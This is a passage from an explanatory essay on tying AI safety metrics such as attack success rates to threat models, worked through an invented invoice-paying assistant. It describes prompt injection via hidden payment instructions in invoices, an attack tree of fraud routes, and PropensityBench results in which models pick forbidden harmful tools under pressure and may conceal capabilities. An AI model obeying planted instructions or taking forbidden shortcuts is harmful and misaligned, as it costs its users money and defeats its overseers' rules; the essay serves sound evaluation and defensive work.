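# Linking evaluation metrics to threat models in AI safety measurement

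## What safety metrics and threat models are, and why they are linked

A safety metric is a number from a test, used as evidence about the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A common one is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, who could harm it, and how. The two are linked because a metric supports a conclusion about safety only for the attackers and losses that its test represents, and the threat model specifies those attackers and losses.

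The risk implied by a 1% attack success rate depends on the attacker and on what the system can do. Suppose a firm has an AI office assistant that reads incoming mail and pays invoices of up to €5,000 without approval. Testers send it 1,000 doctored invoices, each with a hidden instruction to pay a stranger's account, and the assistant obeys 10 of them. A fraudster who sends one such email has a 1% chance of success. If he sends 100 in a month, and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for a published attack on chat models that draws 392 responses to every harmful request. At 1% per response, the attacker succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. A fraudster who rewrites his text after every failure may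 also do far better than the testers did with their fixed list. If the assistant could only sort mail into folders, the same 1% rate would mean a few misfiled letters.

The same published figure can be good news for one purpose and disqualifying for another. In August 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. New safeguards had cut the attack success rate against Anthropic's browser assistant, when it worked without supervision, from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic called this "a meaningful improvement", while Willison (2025), a software developer, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Neither disputed the figure, but Anthropic was comparing the assistant with an earlier product, while Willison was asking whether anyone should let such an assistant act unattended.

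For its later model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment, and added that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The company computed that rate over all the attacks the model met, so it is not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own test report, which gives rates of 0% across 129 browser scenarios with the protective software of Anthropic's products switched on and 3.7% without it. A firm that built its own assistant on the model without that software would be wrong to quote the 0% figure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which someone examines a part or a simplified version of a system and draws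 a conclusion about the whole.

### The terms and the chain

An asset is something the threat model is meant to help protect. In the invented firm it is the money in the bank account; elsewhere it may be private data, human life or other people's computers. The adversary is anyone or anything that could harm an asset on purpose. A useful description of the adversary covers its goal, access, skill and resources. The fraudster, for example, wants money, can send email but cannot see inside the assistant, has ordinary technical skill, and can send 100 messages a month. In some threat models the adversary is the AI system itself, such as a model that sabotages its assigned work. A threat is a path by which an adversary could harm an asset, and the threat model lists these paths.

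A risk scenario is one concrete instance of a threat model, with a target, a time frame and a sequence of steps. For example, within one month, the fraudster sends 100 doctored invoices to the firm's accounts address; the assistant opens one, follows the hidden instruction, and transfers €5,000. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, considers a more serious threat, that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. One outcome of concern is that the model meaningfully helps the non-expert design a plan, and an evaluator can measure whether people with the model need less time to draw one up. CSET cautions that such measures are proxies, since nobody carries out a biological attack to test a model, and planning an attack is not the same as carrying it out.

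A safety claim states that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers a general wording, that a system within its defined scope will do its job "without introducing unacceptable risks". To apply this wording, someone has to fill in the scope, name the risks and decide what is unacceptable. For the office assistant, the claim might be that when it pays invoices of up to €5,000 unattended, a fraudster who can send 100 emails has at most a 5% chance of obtaining any payment in a month.

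A trace link is a recorded connection between a metric and the decision, threat and claim it serves. It can be a single line in the test record, such as "doctored-invoice success rate; serves the 5% claim about outside fraudsters; informs the decision on unattended payment." Readers can use these links to trace a decision to the measured result that informs it.

| Link in the chain | What it settles | Invented office assistant |
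|---|---|---|
| Decision | What someone will do or not do | Whether the assistant may pay up to €5,000 without approval |
| Threat | Who could harm what, and how | An outsider hides payment instructions in an invoice |
| Scenario | One concrete course of events | 100 doctored invoices to one firm in one month |
| Claim | What must hold for the decision | At most a 5% chance that any of them succeeds |
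| Metric | What the test counts | Share of doctored invoices that lead to a payment |
| Threshold | The value at which the decision changes | 0.05% per invoice |
| Result | What the test found | 10 in 1,000, or 1% |

The threshold follows from the claim. If each of 100 emails has an independent chance p of succeeding, then 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The measured rate of 1% is about twenty times too high, so the firm should keep a person in charge of approvals. It could not have learned this from the 1% alone. The firm also needs to set the threshold before seeing the result, because otherwise it can always find one that the assistant passes.

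Chouldechova and her co-authors put the dependence of the metric on the threat model into a formula. For attacks made by prompting, their threat model has three parts: a criterion s, which settles whether a response counts as a success for the attacker; a distribution D of the harmful requests that attackers would make; and conditions C, which cover the attacker's information, resources and constraints. For a system L and a single attempt per request, the quantity of interest is

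α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with the request P drawn from D, under conditions C.

An attack success rate is an estimate of α, based on a finite list of requests and an imperfect judge of the responses. Changing s, D or C changes α, even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues find that many studies nonetheless move quickly from an unspecified idea of "safety" to a set of prompts and a table of rates. Their definition does not include how much harm a successful attack would do. Anyone making a decision needs that information, which has to come from the list of assets.

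### Three older fields

Threat modelling comes from computer security. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* points to Edward Amoroso's attack trees of 1994, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps, and to STRIDE, a checklist of kinds of attack that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999. That year they also wrote an internal Microsoft document, "The threats to our products", and Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* dates the company's first documented method to it. By 2008 the method had four steps: draw how data flows through the product, list the threats to each element of the drawing, choose a remedy for each threat, and check the work. Fourteen practitioners later reduced threat modelling to four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, how the team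 will respond, and whether the response was good enough. Safety metrics are attempts to answer the last question, which can only be answered once the team has identified what can go wrong.

Two of Shostack's observations apply directly here. People use "threat" for both the attacker and the thing that might go wrong, which is a good reason to call the attacker the "adversary" instead. He also says that Microsoft added DREAD, a risk-scoring scheme, to its method because it seemed obvious that threat modelling should have one. In his judgement, DREAD added numbers without defining their scales, so it could make a risk assessment look algorithmic when it was not.

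Traceability comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that determines what a system must do. It is the ability to follow a requirement back to the person or purpose it came from, and forward to the design, code and tests. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) traces the research field to a 1994 study of industrial practitioners by Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein. It also reports that researchers had spent years on tools that recover trace links automatically, but the tools were still not in ordinary industrial use. Anyone who proposes trace links for AI safety metrics faces the same problem of effort and habit, whether or not the links help.

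The concept of validity, or whether a score means what people take it to mean, comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a teacher tells them they have failed an exam. The claim that the scores predict sweating needs no further defence, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because the scores might reflect academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl call proneness to anxiety a construct, meaning an attribute that nobody can observe directly but that people assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is also a construct, and checking that a metric measures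 its construct is a separate task from linking the metric to a threat.

### Threats and hazards

Security threat modelling is used to protect a system from its surroundings, while hazard analysis, a practice from safety engineering, examines the harm a system may do to the people and things around it. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the single Chinese word that covers both safety and security, takes this distinction from the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. A hazard is any condition that can lead to such harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Examples include a failed part, an operator's slip, or a design that does exactly what its specification demands in a situation nobody foresaw. Because the two fields address different kinds of harm, safety engineers measure failure rates and the hazards they have covered, while security engineers count blocked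 attack paths and the vulnerabilities they have dealt with.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, that AI work mixes up safety and security. One of her examples is red teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model until it produces harmful text. This explores harm that the model does, and Khlaaf would call it boundary or stress testing. She also objects to calling a system safe when it does what its designers intend. A self-driving car that moves into the correct lane for a turn has met its design requirement, but the separate safety requirement is that it must not cross the lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate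 or swerve sharply. She thinks the borrowed terms give AI work a reputation for rigour that it has not earned. She recommends starting from a safety risk assessment and treating threats as one type of hazard within it.

The confusion she describes is real, but her remedy fits some systems better than others. Her 2023 examples are mostly general models such as GPT-3, whose main danger lay in what they produced. An assistant that reads mail from strangers and can move money is also exposed to harm from its surroundings, which is what security engineers worry about. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates safety from security by intent rather than by the direction of harm, treating unintentional failures as safety matters and deliberate attacks as security matters. The two schemes classify misuse differently. If a person gets a chatbot's help to plan a poisoning, this is a security matter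 by intent because the person acts on purpose, but a safety matter by direction because the harm runs from the system outwards. Much AI safety testing concerns this kind of case, so it would be unwise to rely on either tradition alone.

The invented assistant needs both hazard analysis and an analysis of adversaries. It might pay a genuine invoice twice without any adversary being involved, and a list of adversaries would not reveal that fault. Hazard analysis, in turn, can underestimate deliberate exploitation if it treats faults as chance events. A misreading that affects one ordinary invoice in 10,000 is a small nuisance until a fraudster learns what triggers it and triggers it every time. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* gives a case from road vehicles in which an attack invalidates a safety argument. A manufacturer claims to have dealt with every hazardous situation it identified, but an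 attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. Reviewers who look only at the list of hazards have no reason to ask about signatures. The paper therefore favours separate safety and security analyses that exchange information over one merged analysis that loses the distinction between them.

Either analysis has to cover more than the model. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the need to include the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around the system in hazard analysis as the central lesson of the safety-engineering tradition. For example, the likely loss depends on whether somebody at the firm checks the bank statement every Friday, which no test of the model will reveal. The chain from decision to result can also include accidents. When no adversary is involved, a hazard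 replaces the threat, and the metric might be the share of genuine invoices that the assistant pays wrongly.

### Unlinked metrics and uncovered threats

Following the trace links in both directions can reveal two faults. The first is an unlinked metric, for which nobody has recorded a threat, a claim or a decision. Suppose the supplier of the invented assistant also advertises that it refuses 99% of requests for insulting jokes. The figure may be accurate, and it could matter for a public chatbot. But the firm's threat model doesn't cover insults, and the firm would make the same decision about payments if the figure were 80%. The firm should ask what the metric is for before discarding it, because it may relate to a real threat that somebody forgot to write down.

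An uncovered threat is a threat in the threat model that no metric or other evidence addresses. For example, a fraudster who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can send a doctored invoice from an address the firm trusts, and perhaps none of the 1,000 test emails came from such an address. Software engineers look for the equivalent gap when they check that every requirement has a test; *Traceability*, a software-engineering guide, lists this coverage analysis among the benefits of keeping the links. An uncovered threat is the more dangerous of the two faults because it doesn't show in the results. Testing another 10,000 emails from unknown senders would make the report look stronger without closing the gap. Evaluators can find the gap only by comparing their evidence with the threat model, and even then they will miss any threat that the model omits.

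## Writing the threat model

A threat model starts with the decision that the evidence will inform, which limits the search for threats. A mail-reading assistant has hundreds of conceivable faults, but only those that could change the decision are worth recording. The threat model then covers the assets, the adversaries, the paths to harm, a ranking of those paths, and finally the assumptions and exclusions.

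### The steps, applied to the invoice assistant

The invented firm's finance director will decide whether the office assistant may pay invoices without human confirmation. The example now uses more detailed dollar figures, which replace the earlier ones. The director will tolerate losing $25,000 a year to fraud through the assistant. An evaluator can't supply that figure because it depends on how much the firm saves by dropping confirmation and how much loss it can bear.

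The list of assets starts with the money in the bank account. It should also include the confidential mail the assistant reads and the suppliers the firm depends on, who expect prompt payment. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, a threat-modelling method from the company Oak Security, recommends adding "critical invariants", properties that must remain true. For the firm in this example, one might be that money leaves the account only to pay a real supplier's invoice for something the firm ordered. Beyer argues that without such statements, analysts rank a threat by how technical or recent a component looks rather than by what the threat would break.

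The adversary is the same outside fraudster, with the same goal and skill. He can only send mail, so he cannot log in to the firm's systems, read the assistant's instructions or write from a supplier's own mailbox, but he can copy published attacks. The firm expects 50 campaigns a year, each with an attempt budget of 20, meaning that he tries to deceive the assistant 20 times before he gives up, for a total of 1,000 attempts a year. Testers need each of these entries. For example, they use his recorded access to decide whether their simulated fraudster may read the assistant's instructions, and his recorded budget to decide how many tries to give him.

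A threat model has to trace each path to harm through to the loss. On the main path here, the fraudster emails an invoice with a hidden instruction, the assistant follows it and orders a payment, the bank fails to stop the payment, and the firm loses $20,000. The bank stops 80% of fraudulent payments, so the firm loses money on only one in five. An analyst who ended the path at the payment order would overstate the expected loss fivefold.

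A rough upper bound on losses is often enough to rank attack paths. If all 50 campaigns led to a payment order, the firm would expect to lose 50 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year, eight times what it tolerates, so it needs to measure how often they would succeed. A path with a worst case of $2,000 a year could wait, even if the attack were ingenious. The ranking can also change with the access the attacker is assumed to have. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on large language models (LLMs), scores an attack that wastes a model's computing budget as more severe when the attacker needs no privileges than when he needs high privileges.

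Some evidence supports ranking threats early. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared two techniques in an industrial case study, one that considers risk from the start and one that leaves it to the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed feasibility in detail. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The study found no difference in productivity, so part of the gap may reflect the time spent.

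People most often skip the last step, which is writing down the assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) report in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that analysts tend to leave their assumptions implicit. Nobody can check an unwritten assumption, so each one needs to be written down with a review date and an owner responsible for noticing when it stops being true. The invented firm's list might read as follows.

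| Assumption or exclusion | Effect on the result | Owner | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 campaigns a year, 20 attempts each | Sets how many tries the assistant must withstand | Head of IT security | 1 April 2027 |
| The bank stops 80% of fraudulent payments, whatever the trick | Losses double if the true figure is 60% | Treasurer | 1 January 2027 |
| Each payment that gets through costs $20,000, and a campaign ends with the first payment order | Caps the loss from one campaign | Finance director | 1 April 2027 |
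| Excluded: a fraudster who controls a supplier's mailbox | No claim covers this attack | Head of IT security | 1 January 2027 |
| Excluded: dishonest employees | No claim covers this attack | Finance director | 1 April 2027 |

If the threat model excludes the hijacked mailbox, the firm may claim only that unattended payment is safe enough against outsiders who can do no more than send mail. The danger from a hijacked mailbox remains, so the head of IT security has to reopen the question if a supplier reports a break-in.

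### Methods for finding the paths

A group that only brainstorms will mostly list the attacks its members already worry about. Several established methods make the search more systematic, and which one to use depends largely on what the team already has.

STRIDE, the Microsoft checklist, requires a diagram of the outside parties, processes, data stores and data flows, together with a list of security assumptions. The analyst checks the diagram against six kinds of threat:

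- spoofing, or posing as another person or program;
- tampering, or changing data without permission;
- repudiation, or being able to deny an action;
- information disclosure;
- denial of service, or making something unavailable to its users;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining access that the system normally protects.

The kinds of threat that apply depend on the type of element. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes a scheme in which outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation, stores and flows to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and processes to all six kinds. For each kind of threat that applies to an element, the analyst goes through a catalogue of concrete threats, drops those that the assumptions rule out and documents the rest. In the invoice example, the supplier is an outside party whom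 the fraudster may impersonate, the file of suppliers' bank details is a store that he may want to alter, and the assistant is a process whose authority to make payments he may try to use.

STRIDE suits a team that is designing fairly conventional software, but it can produce an unmanageable number of threats. Scandariato and colleagues counted an average of 214 applicable threats for diagrams averaging 14 elements when they treated every element separately. STRIDE works less well for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Beyer objects that it offers little help with an actor who uses legitimate permissions to do harm. For example, the invoice assistant is allowed to pay, so a fraudulent payment passes every permission check. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) reports a related gap after a trial of three threat-modelling techniques.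 All three identified some relevant threats, but they gave limited support for threats from agents' behaviour, from exposure of a model's hidden instructions, and from other software that uses a model's output unsafely. The technique with a notation made for AI components covered the most.

The steps of an attack tree meet at two kinds of node. At an "all of" node the adversary needs every branch, and at an "any of" node one is enough. A small tree for the invented fraudster looks like this:

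- Goal: the firm's money reaches the fraudster. He needs all of:
  - The assistant orders a payment to his account, through any of:
    - (a) it obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice;
    - (b) it pays a plausible invoice for work that nobody ordered;
    - (c) it accepts an email that changes a real supplier's bank details, and then pays that supplier's next invoice;
    - (d) it pays an invoice that he sends from a supplier's hijacked mailbox.
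  - The bank does not stop the payment (a 20% chance).

The fraudster can only send mail, so the analyst removes branch (d) and records the exclusion. Branches (b) and (c) contain no hidden instructions, so a filter for hidden instructions would not stop them, and a test made only of such instructions would not cover them.

The tree also shows how to combine numbers. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that a campaign which tries all three tricks has a 5% chance of succeeding through (a), 3% through (b) and 1% through (c). The chance that at least one works is between 5% (the largest of these) and 9% (their sum), whether or not the branches are independent. Multiplying by the bank's 20% gives a chance of loss between 1% and 1.8% per campaign. The $25,000 tolerance applies to the top of the tree, so it covers the three branches combined. Attack trees are good for examining a goal in depth,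 but, as Beyer points out, the analyst must identify the goal first.

MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI-enabled systems (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*). MITRE's ATT&CK similarly catalogues real-world attacks on computer systems generally. Beyer's caution that ATT&CK does not identify what a firm has to protect applies to ATLAS too, because both catalogue what known adversaries do. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* therefore has analysts identify a system's critical components before prioritising the threats to them. The invented firm could use ATLAS in the same way, to look for variants of branch (a) that its testers had not thought of. ATLAS's size is a drawback. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack calls such resources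 "brilliant and deep" but too slow for a team with a product to ship, though he was introducing his own firm's quicker alternative.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that does not require an adversary. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, and examines every control action (a command that changes something). A command can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it when needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the command "pay this invoice", the assistant might leave a genuine invoice unpaid until the supplier stops deliveries, pay the same invoice twice, pay before the goods arrive, or continue a monthly payment after the contract ends.

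A method that examines actions has an advantage over one that examines parts. Khlaaf criticises AI researchers for borrowing failure modes and effects analysis, a hardware technique that depends on parts breaking at random and at known rates. Software fails because of its design, and harm can emerge from the whole system even when no part is defective. She favours assessing risk at the level of the system, as STPA does. The invented firm could sensibly use STPA for mistaken payments, the attack tree for fraud, and ATLAS to check the tree. STRIDE would be worth the effort if the firm were building the assistant's software itself.

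### When the AI system is the adversary

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) treats the AI system itself, an agent built on a language model, as the adversary. Its 5,874 tasks test whether language models take harmful shortcuts. The threat model assumes that the agent's goal is to complete its assigned task and attributes no malice to it. The danger arises when time or resources run short and a forbidden action becomes the quickest way to finish. The agent has access to tools that simulate dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, where a model copies or modifies itself without human oversight. The assets to protect are adherence to policy, the integrity of the system, and the ethical limits that each scenario sets.

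The threat model also states its assumptions. The tool descriptions are accurate, and the agent is competent to use the tools. It has been told that a safe tool and a harmful tool would both achieve the objective, and explicitly warned about the consequences of the harmful one. Every valid call to the safe tool then returns an error message in which the fault is attributed to the software behind the tool. These conditions are meant to ensure that a model that picks the harmful tool does so from inclination, since it knows the difference and is competent to use either.

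Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of how often a model chooses the harmful tool. When the testers gave the harmful tools innocuous names, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings stayed the same. The assets in the threat model limit what anyone can conclude from these figures, because a policy breach may do no harm or may kill people, and the threat model has no path from the breach to a loss outside the simulation. The 79.0% is evidence about how readily a model breaks an explicit rule when the permitted route keeps failing. To estimate harm, an evaluator would also need to know how often that happens in real use and what the agent could reach.

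The invented fraudster's goal is easy to infer, and the mail system determines his access. An analyst knows less about an AI adversary. Nobody can infer a model's goals from its design, and its own statements are poor evidence of them. Sehwag and colleagues found a stark gap between what models said they knew about safety policies and how they acted. They also warn that a model may conceal capabilities, or gain new ones quickly through further training or new tools. The entries in the threat model have to change to account for these differences.

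The analyst writes down several possible goals and tests each. PropensityBench does something similar by varying the kind of pressure. Some scenarios involve short deadlines, money or scarce resources, while others offer the agent more power or threaten its continued operation. The access entry should list what the agent has permission to use and what it could reach if a barrier failed, and it needs a new date whenever the model or its tools change. The attempt budget becomes the number of occasions for misconduct, which for the invoice assistant is the number of invoices it handles.

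If the goal remains unknown, the analyst can still ask Beyer's question about administrators and other trusted insiders: "what can this actor cause?" The assistant cannot pay out more than the account holds or the bank's limits allow, whatever its inclinations. If that worst case is tolerable, the firm needs no theory of the assistant's motives. Otherwise, as will be the case for an agent with wide powers, the firm must either reduce those powers or find evidence about how the agent behaves. Beyer adds that mainstream methods consider each actor separately and so underestimate risk when safety depends on several parties acting independently. A firm would face this problem if it used a second copy of the same model to approve the first copy's payments, because an email that deceived one might well deceive the other.

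### How well threat modelling works

Scandariato and colleagues made the most detailed measurement, observing 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 of them, in ten teams, applied STRIDE to an online newspaper publishing system, using a 50-page description and Microsoft's catalogue of threats. Two security experts judged the reports. On average, a team found 21.1 valid threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 that were wrong. Precision, the share of reported threats that were valid, averaged 0.81, but recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found, averaged only 0.36.

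One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams took about 25 hours, but those that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method as easy to moderately hard and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. In the third year, another 16 students worked on a version of the system with some security controls, and their recall was 0.31.

The participants were students working on one system, and professionals might do better. The experts also counted misses against Microsoft's catalogue, which excludes any threat the catalogue lacks, so we cannot tell from the study how many real attacks a team would have failed to foresee. Even so, a recall of about a third from motivated people with a checklist is reason to be cautious about claims that tests cover "all identified threats".

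The exercise seemed to improve the students' thinking. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. Beforehand, all of them neglected how users would prove their identity, although the assignment explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, they specified hard-to-guess credentials, protected channels and sessions that expire. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation, and a second attempt would probably have been better even without the analysis.

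Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, studied New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. They gave 25 staff members, 37% of the workforce, one hour of training in a method that starts from the asset everything else depends on and works outwards to its weaknesses. Each then applied the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average. In their 25 plans, the participants proposed 147 defences, and they considered 64% of these new or an improvement on existing ones. Two senior leaders judged 24 of the plans at least somewhat likely to address the threats named in them, but only 16 detailed enough to carry out immediately.

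Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were still using the method in their daily work. Over 120 days, the defences that participants designed and the organisation installed blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three weaknesses in public web servers. The researchers counted only what the new defences caught in previous blind spots, so the evidence that the defences helped is fairly direct. The evidence that threat modelling led to those defences is weaker, because the study had no comparison group, and 25 volunteers who spent the same hours discussing security in some other way might also have found blind spots. The researchers did not try to count the threats that participants missed.

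### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can draft a list of threats in minutes, but published results vary with the scoring method. The best figures come from Adamov and colleagues, who used two applications with 70 deliberate flaws between them. Their tool, ThreMoLIA, runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 and covered 65 of the flaws in its best configuration, while Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool covered 39. One application was a mock bank with an AI customer-support service, and Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in that service. Scoring against known flaws is better than scoring against one expert's opinion, but this measure doesn't penalize irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed everything imaginable would score 100%. Adamov and colleagues were also evaluating their own tool, and its best result for the mock bank merged two sets of runs.

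Comparisons with human analysts are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 threat models from six tools against the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools did poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three LLMs on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The LLMs produced plausible threats, including some not among the known ones, but without the depth and reliability of experts.

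*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that language models asked to classify threats to mobile networks usually labelled eavesdropping only as information disclosure, although an eavesdropper can use what he learns to impersonate someone or alter data later. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tried 52 configurations of eight models on a similar task and found that larger models did not consistently improve results, or improve them enough for reliable threat modelling. Newer models may well do better, but a firm would still have to confirm that for its own kind of system.

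A language model used to check another model's draft may miss the same threats, as *ThreatForest* (2026), a system that drafts attack trees, acknowledges. In that system, the checking model can only lower a score and must cite a concrete defect, and human experts are asked to flag threats that do not apply. These measures are better at removing false entries than at finding missing ones. Beyer would let language models extract information and widen coverage but leave judgements of severity to senior reviewers. He also wants every material threat to be traceable to a source, an assumption or some other part of the threat model.

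An entry should be useful as well as correct. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest that a good description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, argues why the threat matters and fits the system. "Prompt injection, high severity" is accurate for the invoice assistant but meets none of these criteria. A tester could do much more with this description: "An outsider who can only send mail hides a payment instruction in an invoice, and the assistant pays because it treats text in attachments as orders. The remedy is to keep such text away from the payment tool. Up to $200,000 a year is at stake."

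## Deriving metrics from the threat model

A threat description gives testers an attack to simulate, but they still have to decide what to count and how high a count would change the decision. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) set out four steps: define the decision, specify the threat models and risk scenarios, derive the critical capabilities, and set a threshold for each. They wrote the paper at Pattern Labs, which designs security tests for AI models. The paper covers dangerous capabilities, meaning model abilities that would help someone cause serious harm.

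### From the decision to a threshold

In their example, a decision maker, such as a regulator, must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The worry is that it might enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure.

To define the decision, the evaluator finds out who will use the results and how. Here, experts will analyse the results before the regulator decides, so the evaluator can report detailed findings that an automatic pass-or-fail rule couldn't use. The regulator cares only about the coming year and its own territory, so the evaluator doesn't need a test about attacking nuclear plants if the territory has none.

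The threat model then narrows the adversary to insiders, developers who already work for an infrastructure operator, which rules out several more tests. Such a developer can program and knows something about the infrastructure, so a model's help with either adds little. He doesn't need to research the target from outside, so the regulator can drop tests of that skill, although they would matter if the adversary were a stranger. But he may well be unable to carry out the attack itself, so Gekker and colleagues choose to test lateral movement, which means getting from one computer on a network to other, more important ones while remaining able to run malicious code.

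Most threats require several capabilities, and an evaluator can't test them all equally well. The paper recommends giving priority to those that would make a critical difference to the adversary, which are usually of three kinds:

- capabilities that remove a bottleneck, a step that adversaries struggle to get past;
- capabilities that deal with the most challenging parts of the work;
- capabilities that let an adversary operate on a much larger scale.

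The kinds overlap. For the insider, lateral movement could be both the bottleneck and the hardest part.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed before testing, at which someone must take a stated action. Gekker and colleagues want it to have three properties. It must be reasonably convenient to measure, so if the threshold is "high-school level", at least an expert must be able to recognise that level. It must correspond strongly to the threat, so that there is reason to expect more danger from a model that crosses it. It must also be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the same results will agree on whether the model has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues would rather have experts argue while designing the test than after seeing the results, so they prefer thresholds stated as capabilities to thresholds stated as levels of risk.

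In the example, security software monitors the network, and malicious code that it catches will probably do no damage. The test should therefore run against the security products that the state requires operators to use. The model reaches the threshold if its code moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. Testers can easily measure this and agree on the result. The threshold is less clearly tied to the threat, because the paper gives no reason for choosing 10% rather than 2%. An insider who could keep trying unnoticed might do serious harm with a much lower success rate.

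The threat model also affects the scoring. Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, can score a model on whether it completes a whole exercise or on the average share of sub-tasks it completes. Gekker and colleagues consider the whole-exercise score suitable when the threat is a model acting alone. The sub-task score is more useful when the threat is a human adversary, who may need help with only one part.

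Gekker and colleagues call their paper a practitioners' perspective and leave experimental validation to future work. Their advice rests on experience and on examples of tests that went wrong. They don't compare decisions based on tests derived from a threat model with decisions based on other tests.

### Goals, questions and metrics

Software engineers had a similar method long before anyone tested language models. Basili, Caldiera and Rombach's *The Goal Question Metric Approach* describes a procedure that derives each metric from a question and each question from a goal. It began as a way to evaluate defects in projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each goal has a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. In the paper's example, a project manager (the viewpoint) wants to improve (the purpose) the timeliness (the issue) of change request processing (the object). One question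 is how fast the processing is now, which the manager can answer with the average time, the standard deviation and the percentage of cases over an upper limit. Another is whether the process is improving, which the manager can answer by dividing the current average by an earlier one.

Basili and colleagues argue that starting from the metrics "will not work", because software has many observable characteristics, from lines of code to the severity of failures, and without a goal nobody can tell which ones to use or how to interpret them. They report that NASA, Hewlett Packard and Motorola, among others, have applied their approach of starting from goals, which shows that it is usable but not that it leads to better decisions. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a similar four-stage method for building an assessment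 from an organisation's objectives.

Goal-Question-Metric doesn't require specifying an adversary, so using it for security also requires a threat model. If the goal were only to "improve the assistant's security", almost any test result would answer some question. The invented firm can set a more specific goal. The purpose is to decide whether to allow unattended payment, the issue is loss to outside fraud, the object is the assistant's handling of invoices, and the viewpoint is the finance director's. The main question is how often a fraudster's campaign would lead the assistant to order a payment. The firm also needs to ask whether the assistant still pays genuine invoices on time, both because suppliers care about this and because an assistant that never paid anyone would get a perfect result on the main question.

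### The metric and threshold for the invoice assistant

The firm needs to adapt Gekker and colleagues' third step. They ask what a model could do for an adversary who uses it as a tool, whereas the firm needs to know how easily an adversary could deceive its assistant. The firm is measuring a weakness rather than a capability, but it can still derive the metric from the threat model.

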